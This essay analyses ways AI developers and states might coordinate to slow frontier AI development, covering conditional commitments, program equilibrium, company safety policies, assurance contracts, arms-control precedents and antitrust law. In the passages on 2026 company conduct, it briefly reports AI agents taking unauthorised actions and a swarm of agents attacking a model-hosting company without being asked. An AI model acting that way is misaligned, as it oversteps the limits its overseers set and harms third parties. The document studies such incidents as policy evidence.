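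Two-player models also make the problem look easier than it may be. With many developers, one that cheats can lead all the others to abandon restraint, and a newcomer may never have agreed to restrain itself. Han and colleagues report that in an earlier version of their model with more developers, the range in which developers choose safety unprompted disappears as the number of developers grows. The models also treat each company or state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out an employee who exposes cheating or a ministry that hides it from its own government.

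Inspection can let a rival see too much, a risk that is hard to put into a payoff table. Gan counts the resources that countries spend on monitoring but leaves out this risk. In conventional arms control it can be decisive, since the openness that proves compliance may also expose a country's weaknesses.

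## Conditional and reciprocal commitments

In the repeated game, each developer paces as long as the others do and races once it learns that one of them has stopped. A conditional commitment makes such a rule public, as a promise to act that binds only if named parties act or a named event occurs. It is the easiest of the mechanisms to try, because a company can make one in a blog post, without a treaty or a new institution.

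A conditional commitment needs a trigger, an action, a way to know when the trigger has occurred, and a rule for when the action ends. Suppose a company promises to postpone its next large training run (the action) if its two closest rivals postpone theirs (the trigger). The company must be able to learn whether the rivals have in fact postponed, and it needs a rule for resuming, either when the danger has passed or when a rival has broken its word.

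The way back also determines how harshly the parties punish cheating. In the running example (3 a month for joint pacing, 1 for racing, 5 for cheating in secret, δ = 0.9), discovery set off a permanent race. Suppose instead that everyone races for k months after a discovery and then returns to pacing. A cheat gains 2 a month during the detection lag of L months and loses 2 a month for the next k months. Pacing is at least as good as cheating when

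**δ^L ≥ 1/(2 − δ^k).**

The last column below shows the value of pacing to an honest developer if there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each month. Without false alarms, the value is 30.

| Race after a discovery | Longest lag that still deters cheating | Value of pacing with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 27.8 |
| 12 months | 5 months | 25.1 |
| Permanent | 6 months | 23.8 |

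A year-long race deters cheating almost as well as a permanent one and does less damage if the alarm was false. A three-month race does much less damage after an honest mistake, but it deters cheating only if the others discover it within two months.

### Why "I will if you will" is ambiguous

Suppose two developers each promise to slow down if the other does, and to race otherwise. Both keep their promises whether they both slow down or both race, and both outcomes are stable, as in the stag hunt. If each waits for the other to slow down first, they can go on racing indefinitely.

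Moshe Tennenholtz found a way around this in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a computer program that chooses for it, and each program can read the other's text. One such program paces if the other's text is identical to its own and races otherwise. If both developers submit it, both pace and get 3. If only one submits it, that program races and the other developer gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching, even if they play only once.

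This removes the ambiguity because the condition is about the rival's rule, which exists before anyone acts, so a program can check it without waiting for the rival to move. The developers still have to choose the rule. If both submitted programs that always race, neither could do better by changing its program alone. But the matching program is safe to try, because it also races against a rival that always races and gets the same payoff of 1.

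A program that paces only if the rival's program has identical text is fragile, because one misplaced comma starts a race. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a less fragile program. With a small probability ε it paces. Otherwise it simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one simulation paces without simulating further, after about 1/ε steps on average. Every simulation above it copies that choice, so both developers pace even though ε is small.

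A published policy is the closest thing a company has to a readable program, but the resemblance is loose. Rivals can read the policy, but they can't be sure that the company will follow it. The company can also rewrite it, while Tennenholtz's result needs a rule that will still be in force when it is time to act on it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, in September 2023, and by July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was in effect.

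### Promises tied to rivals and promises tied to tests

An AI company can make its restraint conditional on what its rivals do or on what its own model does in tests, and much of the confusion about companies' promises comes from mixing up the two. Holden Karnofsky argued for commitments based on tests in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his scheme, if a model reaches a specified capability, the developer must have specified protections in place, or delay deployment or development until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help.

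A developer that promises to delay a model if it fails safety tests can tell from its own results when the promise applies, without inspecting its rivals. But it bears the burden of the delay alone, and the promise does not stop a less scrupulous rival from overtaking it. Outsiders also have to trust the developer to test honestly and to choose tests that a dangerous model would fail. A promise that depends on rivals' conduct shares the burden, but requires the developer to know what is happening inside other companies.

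*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) combines conditional and reciprocal commitments. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which rely respectively on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor and a legal requirement.

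The notification step gives a developer that finds something alarming in its own model less reason to hide it, because reporting the finding also stops rivals who would otherwise overtake the developer. But the developer might still prefer not to look, and a rival that thinks its own model is safe may resent stopping for someone else's. The scheme therefore depends on all developers testing with similar rigour, which the two voluntary versions do little to ensure.

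### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy was an if-then commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which suggests that one company's commitment can spread to others without an agreement between them.

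Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It argues, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

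The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. If every leading company adopted this rule, a company that was far ahead would slow down, but companies in a close race would all keep going. The rule would therefore fail when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

Critics were divided on how much Anthropic had given up. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of its own judgement of benefits and risks, though he credits it with admitting this openly. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued over whether the old promise had always been conditional. One replied that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others adopted equivalent policies, it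 could have written that. This seems right, because a rival or regulator who planned around the 2023 text had no reason to expect that competitors' behaviour would release Anthropic from it.

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post on the growing share of AI development that it delegates to AI. In it, Anthropic says it wants to help build systems that would let developers verify that others worldwide had really slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause, provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is its clearest conditional statement about rivals, and Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes it in full.

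This is weaker than a promise because Anthropic "expects" to slow down and does not say which developers count or how long the pause would last. Most importantly, the condition cannot be met until someone builds the means of verification. Requiring verification is still sensible because it protects Anthropic against a rival that only pretends to stop. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

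By September Anthropic was willing to go first on a smaller commitment, admitting embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that all companies do this, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators because the other proposals needed other parties. Amodei considered the proposals urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to.

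According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and backed independent evaluators. Anthropic had made its commitment unconditionally, and within days OpenAI, its main rival, pledged to match it. The commitment required fairly little of either company and slowed nobody down. Even so, Zvi finds that neither company has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

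### What the companies have done

The companies' conduct in 2026 did not match their promises well. Six months after dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only one leading company, OpenAI, had disclosed such a pause before. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

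Anthropic's six-week delay in November had no such trigger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model does capabilities research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's voluntary actions "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise.

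Each company paused without waiting for a rival to slow down. In stag hunt terms, pausing alone for a few weeks must have set them back less than the argument for version 3.0 implied. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when leading US companies are often only a few months apart, which also suggests that a company can pause alone for part of the length of its lead, but not for several times that length. Conditional promises matter mainly for longer pauses, and so far no company has tested one.

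OpenAI moved closer to a shared promise in November. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November, within hours of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Common standards would keep a cautious developer from losing out to a careless one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

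The trigger would depend largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Pachocki uses its logarithm, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower values mean better predictions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his figures, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

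A limit on perplexity, unlike the computing thresholds in the treaty proposals, would still apply to a capable model that needed little computation to train. But perplexity misses improvements made after initial training. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed all of OpenAI's progress between the two, including its first reasoning models.

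Rivals also can't easily check one another's scores, which vary with the test data and with how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI computes its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal includes an action and a measure to trigger it, but Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) makes a similar complaint about Pachocki's milestone.

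OpenAI is open about making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). When it published its own perplexity scores, it gave competitors valuable information about its progress before anyone had agreed to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic had also nearly swapped positions since June, with OpenAI now proposing standards agreed between companies and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanting a law.

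### The White House Accord and earlier pledges

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which shows what companies will promise when nobody can penalise them. Under the Accord, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

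The Accord contains no promise to slow down, and no company's duties depend on what the others do. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* finds that it adds little to earlier commitments except regular meetings to set standards, which might make it legally safer for the companies to cooperate. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

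On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force added dates to the promises (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have their board committees meet. The dates make the promises easier to test, because anyone can see whether a company has named an auditor on time, and a company that hasn't can be asked why. But a company could meet every deadline and still have a weak auditor and a board committee that doesn't challenge management.

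Earlier pledges to the White House give some idea of what to expect. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and information sharing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades the companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

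The method counts only public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but does not disclose how would score badly. The scores therefore measure what outsiders can confirm better than they measure what companies do. For a conditional promise, what outsiders can confirm matters almost as much, because a rival can respond only to conduct it can observe. The wide spread of scores also suggests that, without penalties, companies behave very differently under the same commitments.

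### How states have reciprocated

States have far more experience than companies with restraint that no one enforces. *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), by the psychologist Charles Osgood, sets out a method called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a bargain, and invites the other to respond in kind. The concession should be easy to check and small enough that the side making it could still defend itself if the other took advantage. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. The opening concession serves the same purpose as the small chance of pacing outright in Oesterheld's program, since it gives the other side something to copy.

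The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 worked roughly this way, and its collapse shows the danger of relying on such an arrangement. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, having just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Those two countries kept testing until the end of October, and the Soviet Union resumed testing before stopping again in early November. None of the three then tested for almost three years, although they had no treaty or inspectors.

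The terms were loose throughout. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing after giving notice. France, which had made no commitment, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after preparing in secret, and cited French tests among its reasons. It set off more than 50 explosions in about two months. The United States answered with underground tests within two weeks, but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962.

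The other powers knew about the Soviet tests at once, but they had missed the preparation and needed months to catch up. An AI pause that covered only training runs would have the same weakness, because the parties could keep adding chips, data and staff.

Reciprocity eventually led to a treaty. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. Each could detect atmospheric explosions from outside the others' territory, which made the promise fairly safe. They left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on inspections.

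The fastest success began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to respond, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives removed thousands of weapons from service without a negotiated text, but they had no provision for inspection. US officials later complained that Russia had not carried out everything it had promised, and the two sides had no agreed way to settle the question.

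The 1991 case is encouraging, but it was easy. The Soviet Union was breaking up, both governments feared losing control of scattered warheads, and neither needed short-range weapons as much as before. Bush could have made most of his cuts safely even if Gorbachev had done nothing. Admitting evaluators to an AI company is similar, since it is worth doing regardless of what other companies do. Going a year without training new models is riskier to do alone, because a rival that kept going might gain a lead that the others could not close.

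The United States and China have taken only small steps so far. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The U.S. government calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

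Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may build. In Osgood's terms they are reasonable first moves because they require little sacrifice and are easy to observe, and an incident channel could later carry the notifications that coordinated pausing needs. They are not yet reciprocity on pacing, which would require one government to slow something down and ask the other to match it. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China while it negotiates. GRIT allows a side to keep its strength, but Beijing may not see an offer to talk as much of a concession if the chip controls stay in place.

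### Cheating and the drift toward a central authority

Conditional commitments cope well with open defection. If a rival announces a new training run, everyone else's promises lapse and they can respond at once, without anyone's permission. Secret defection is much harder to handle, because the promise itself doesn't help anyone detect it sooner.

A stricter trigger would protect better against cheating but make the commitment harder to start. If Anthropic slows down only after verifying that its rivals have, it cannot lose much to a rival that cheats, but it may wait indefinitely for a way to verify. It could start sooner by accepting its rivals' word, though they might deceive it. The sensible compromise is to begin on trust with steps that would do it little harm if rivals cheated, and to reserve longer pauses for cases where rivals can check each other's conduct.

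These commitments create little risk of a central authority. Each party decides for itself whether to promise, whether the trigger has occurred and whether to withdraw, so nobody acquires the power to compel the rest. That could change if the parties let someone else judge whether the trigger has occurred. In Alaga and Schuett's third version, one auditor tests several developers' models, and a failed test obliges all of them to pause. As long as the developers can dismiss the auditor, it falls well short of a central authority. If a law required them to obey its findings, as in the fourth version, they could no longer leave, and whoever chose the tests and set the thresholds would in effect control the industry's pace.

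## Assurance contracts and participation thresholds

Developers that each promise to slow down if the others do can end up waiting for one another indefinitely. An assurance contract avoids this by having them all start slowing down at the same time. Each developer signs a pledge that takes effect only once enough others have signed, and gives up nothing if too few do.

An organiser publishes a pledge, such as to start no training run above a certain size for six months, and sets a deadline and a threshold number of signatures. If enough parties sign by the deadline, the pledge binds all of them from the same day; otherwise it lapses. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

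### Choosing the threshold

Suppose ten developers each value a joint pause at 5 and would lose progress worth 3 by joining it. Each signer then gains a net 2 if the pause happens. The table shows what one developer gets by signing or refusing, depending on how many of the other nine sign.

| Others who sign | Threshold ten: sign | Threshold ten: refuse | Threshold eight: sign | Threshold eight: refuse |
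|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With a threshold of ten, a developer never does worse by signing than by refusing. If all nine others sign, the pause happens only if it signs too. If anyone else refuses, the pledge lapses and the developer loses nothing by having signed. With a threshold of eight, a developer that expects eight others to sign will get the pause anyway, so it gains 5 by staying out and only 2 by joining. If three developers stay out for this reason, only seven sign and the pledge fails.

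*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that must build a dike before a flood. A resident may stay at home because he fears too few others will come and his work will be wasted, or he may free ride because he expects enough others to come without him. Starting work only if enough people come removes the fear of wasted effort, but it does nothing about free riding unless the dike needs everyone.

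Unanimity has its own weakness because universal refusal is also stable. A developer that expects another to refuse has no reason to sign, and even a small cost can then deter it. Suppose lawyers and board meetings cost each signer 0.1, and each of the other nine developers is 70% likely to sign. The chance that all nine sign is about 4%, so the expected gain from signing is 0.08, less than the 0.1 cost.

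Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, are more optimistic about simple refunds. In their model, people offer any amount towards a streetlight and get their money back if the offers don't cover its cost. Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbours values it at 0.6. Both may offer nothing, since neither would pay for the whole light alone. But offering more than 0.6 would be foolish, and if each neighbour is sure the other won't do it, an offer below 0.4 can never get the light built. Once Bagnoli and Lipman assume that nobody offers more than the light is worth to them, even by mistake, the neighbours always build it when it is worth building.

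The proof assumes that everybody knows what the light is worth to everybody else. Rival AI companies don't know how much the others value a pause, and each has reason to understate how much it wants one so that the others make the larger concessions.

Bagnoli and Lipman's extension to several streetlights may be more useful for pacing. If people make one round of offers and the total decides how many lights they get, someone can cut his offer and lose only the last light. The remedy is to fund one light at a time and stop as soon as a round falls short. By the same logic, developers could agree to a one-month pause under an all-or-nothing contract and then sign a new one for the next month, instead of letting the number of signatures set the length of the pause.

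### Paying signers if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if the pledge falls short. If the bonus is 0.5 in the ten-party example and the threshold is ten, a developer that signs gets 0.5 instead of 0 if anyone else refuses, and 2 instead of 0 if everyone else signs. Signing is strictly better whatever the others do, so even a developer that expects the pledge to fail has a reason to sign.

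The bonus helps less with a threshold of eight, because a developer that expects eight others to sign still does better by staying out. It does rule out an outcome where nobody signs, since any developer could then earn 0.5 by signing. But each developer would still prefer to be one of the two that stay out. If all ten sign with the same probability, chosen so that none gains by changing its own, the pledge reaches eight signatures about 34% of the time without the bonus and just under half the time with it.

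Somebody outside the group has to fund the bonus. In Tabarrok's model, an entrepreneur pays it if the contract fails and collects a price from each signer if it succeeds. An AI pause has no obvious seller, so the most likely sponsor is a government or foundation that wants the pause. The developers could pay into a fund beforehand, but they would first have to agree to do so, which is a smaller version of the same coordination problem.

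In the example, the sponsor pays nothing if all ten developers sign and at most 4.5 if nine do. If one unit is a billion dollars, the sponsor must have $4.5 billion ready and be confident that it won't have to spend the money. A developer that privately values the pause at 2 would refuse to sign, because joining costs 3, and the sponsor would then owe the other nine. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* makes a similar point about raising money from large groups, where it is hard to find many people who all value the good above some minimum. A sponsor can study ten companies more easily than a large crowd, but the companies are also better at concealing what they want.

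Offering a bonus can signal that a project is strong. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more likely to offer one because they rarely have to pay it. A sponsor that had sounded out the developers in private could offer a bonus partly to show each of them that it expected the rest to sign.

When parties place different, private values on a good, even a well-designed contract often fails. Tabarrok derives the most profitable contract for an entrepreneur who knows only how those values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold is about half the group, and the contract fails about half the time even when the good costs nothing to produce. If they cluster around the middle, the best threshold in his example with 100 people is all 100. Requiring unanimity therefore suits parties that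 want a pause about equally, but the leading developer and one six months behind probably do not.

### What the experiments found

Several laboratory experiments have tested refund bonuses with real money. In the earliest, *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017), participants made their offers simultaneously and responded to the bonuses broadly as the theory predicts. As it also predicts, very high bonuses reduced the funding rate, because people can prefer the payment they receive if funding fails to the project itself.

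Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, built a small crowdfunding site for 120 students in groups of ten. Each project was worth a random amount between 20 and 100 to each student, and students knew only their own amounts. They had two minutes to offer a combined 300 for a project and could watch the total rise. If the total fell short, they got their money back plus a bonus of 0, 10 or 20% of what they had offered.

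When two projects competed for support, the 20% bonus raised the success rate from about 30% to about 60%. When there was only one project, 58% succeeded without the bonus, and adding it made no clear difference. Cason and Zubrickas think having to choose between projects makes coordination harder. AI developers face a similar choice because OpenAI and Anthropic back different plans for pacing, and a company can cite its support for one plan as a reason not to sign another.

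A later experiment with 280 students tested when to pay the bonus. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, offered two projects at a time under similar rules and found these success rates.

| Bonus if the project fails | Projects funded |
|---|---|
| None | 43.5% |
| 20% on all offers | 60.5% |
| 20% on offers in the first minute only | 67.0% |

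The difference between the two bonus schemes could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the sponsor less. Without a bonus, projects that started slowly usually failed by a wide margin, apparently because people took low early offers as a sign that others were free riding. A sponsor of an AI pledge might therefore do best to reward the first few signatories.

The closest match to an AI pause is *Breaking Ground* (2026), by the same three economists. Participants owned separate assets that were worth more together, and each could only accept or refuse an offer for theirs. The sale went through if enough owners accepted, but those who held out could earn more, like the developers who stay out when the threshold is eight. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35%, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

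Refunds matter less when contributions are useful even below the threshold. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) tested a game of this kind in *No Refund, No Problem*. Almost every group reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only weakly. Pacing may be partly like this, since a delay by one or two leading developers could allow some time for safety work even if the rest kept going.

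The evidence that bonuses help people reach a threshold is fairly good, at least for students playing for about $25. It is much less useful for predicting whether signers would keep their word. AI developers could break their promises, but participants in the crowdfunding experiments could not, because a computer collected their money as soon as an offer succeeded.

### A pledge for researchers

In May 2026 a proposal called *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applied the idea to employees. Each signer would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed too. The proposal does not specify either number. Signers could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

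The organisers would first survey employees to see whether any version of the pledge appealed to them. They would then open a website where researchers signed with their real names, which would stay confidential unless the pledge took effect. The site would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab. Even an unsuccessful pledge might influence governments, because its signers would have offered to risk their jobs, which signing *Pacing the Frontier* did not require.

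The organisers would have to check that each signer worked at a frontier lab without alerting the employer. Authenticating a work email address always carries some risk, according to the proposal, which has no real solution to the problem. A leak would expose people who had only said what they would do if others joined them, so signing would carry a risk even if the pledge failed.

If the pledge succeeded, the signers could lose their jobs. Many researchers at American companies are foreign nationals, and those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face consequences beyond dismissal. A colleague who did not sign would benefit from the slowdown and keep his job. Within a lab, the pledge therefore has the same free-rider problem as a threshold of eight.

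Requiring N signatures from every lab also gives each lab's staff a veto. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, there would be about a 21% chance that all of them did. Dropping the two Chinese labs would raise that chance to 33%, but would leave out the competitors that American companies most often cite as their reason for not slowing down.

One reader of the proposal objected that a few labs that did not take part could undo its effect. He estimated that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need staff from xAI to join. He also suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve less. The proposal's author replied that labs still need their researchers, but accepted that researchers may be losing this leverage.

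These objections are strong against a year-long pause but weaker against one shorter than the leaders' head start. The public counts are harder to defend. A slow start could discourage later signers, as it did in the crowdfunding experiments. The proposal also lets people revoke their pledges, so nervous signers could withdraw just as the count neared N. A fixed deadline, with no count published until some minimum had signed, would reduce both problems.

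### Treaties that wait for enough parties

States have long used participation thresholds. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 ratifications to take effect, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. It took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

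The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set a much stricter condition. It can take effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. Nine of those ratifications are missing, so the treaty is not in force despite more than 170 others. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Monitoring stations already operate, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

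Requiring ratification by a list of named parties gives each of them a veto, and it can also antagonise them. India, which had already refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, objected in 1996 to a clause that made the treaty depend on its consent. A party whose ratification becomes decisive can demand concessions in return. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the protocol could not reach its emissions threshold without Russia, which obtained the European Union's support for joining the World Trade Organization before it ratified in 2004.

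In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studies why countries join environmental treaties when they could let others bear the cost. He looks for agreements that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, and finds that these can attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would achieve separately.

The example of the ten developers can illustrate his reasoning if the value of a pause depends on how many join. Suppose each participant adds 0.5 to everyone's benefit, so a pause by all ten is still worth 5 to each, and joining still costs 3. Seven participants would each gain 0.5. If one left, the other six would only break even and have no reason to continue, so all seven stay. With eight participants, one could leave and get 3.5 instead of 1, because the other seven would carry on. Only a pause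 by seven is stable, and its total gain is 14, compared with 20 if all ten joined.

A threshold of ten would solve this if the parties stuck to it, but Barrett doubts that they could credibly threaten not to pause unless all ten sign. If nine have signed and the tenth refuses, each of the nine would still gain 1.5 by pausing, and the tenth knows this. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its restrictions on trade with non-members, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. The protocol's participation threshold helped countries join together in numbers large enough to make membership attractive.

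An AI agreement could copy the Montreal formula and take effect only when its members include, for example, at least five developers that together control 90% of frontier compute, the large clusters of advanced chips needed to train and run the most capable models. No small company could then block it. The United States and China would still have vetoes in practice, because neither is likely to accept a long pause without the other. A sensible agreement would therefore set a low threshold for easy measures, such as reporting incidents, and keep the high one for a halt in training. The test-ban treaty has one threshold for everything, so its missing ratifications delay the inspections as well as the ban.

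### After the pledge takes effect

An assurance contract removes the danger of going first but doesn't prevent cheating afterwards. In the ten-party example, a developer that signs and pauses gets 2, while one that signs and secretly keeps training gets 5 as long as the others don't notice. The contract even makes cheating easier to arrange, since a dishonest developer can supply the tenth signature itself. The refund bonus doesn't help, because it rewards developers for signing, not for pausing.

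The organiser has little power if the trigger is mechanical, because it only counts signatures, announces the result on the deadline and releases everyone if the number is too low. Bagnoli and Lipman remark that hardly anyone would call a charity that collects donations, such as United Way, a central authority. An organiser that could also extend the deadline, lower the threshold or decide which companies count as frontier labs would have real influence over when a pause began, so the pledge should fix all three in advance. The researcher pledge needs more care, because its organiser would hold a confidential list of names, and a leak could end careers.

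Developers could deter cheating by each leaving a deposit with the organiser, which they would lose if caught. Secret training brings 3 more than pausing, so if the others had an even chance of detecting it, each deposit would have to be at least 6. But then someone must decide whether a developer has cheated, and that role carries much more power than an organiser has when only counting signatures.

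## Antitrust law and the risk of a cartel

US law may forbid AI developers from signing an assurance contract to pause, because competitors would be promising one another to hold back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade" and makes no exception for competitors who think their product is dangerous. The government can sue or prosecute companies that break it, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

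### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Courts judge some agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Others are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Price-fixing is the standard example, and limits on output usually get the same treatment. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause looks like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

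The companies could ask a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some things. AI developers would find that argument harder to make, since each can build models without the others. A genuine joint project would be easier to defend. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A statute on research ventures also gives such projects partial protection. But if each company sets its own timetable, the agreement no longer requires any of them to slow down.

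Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, so a court could not ask whether it was too dangerous in engineering.

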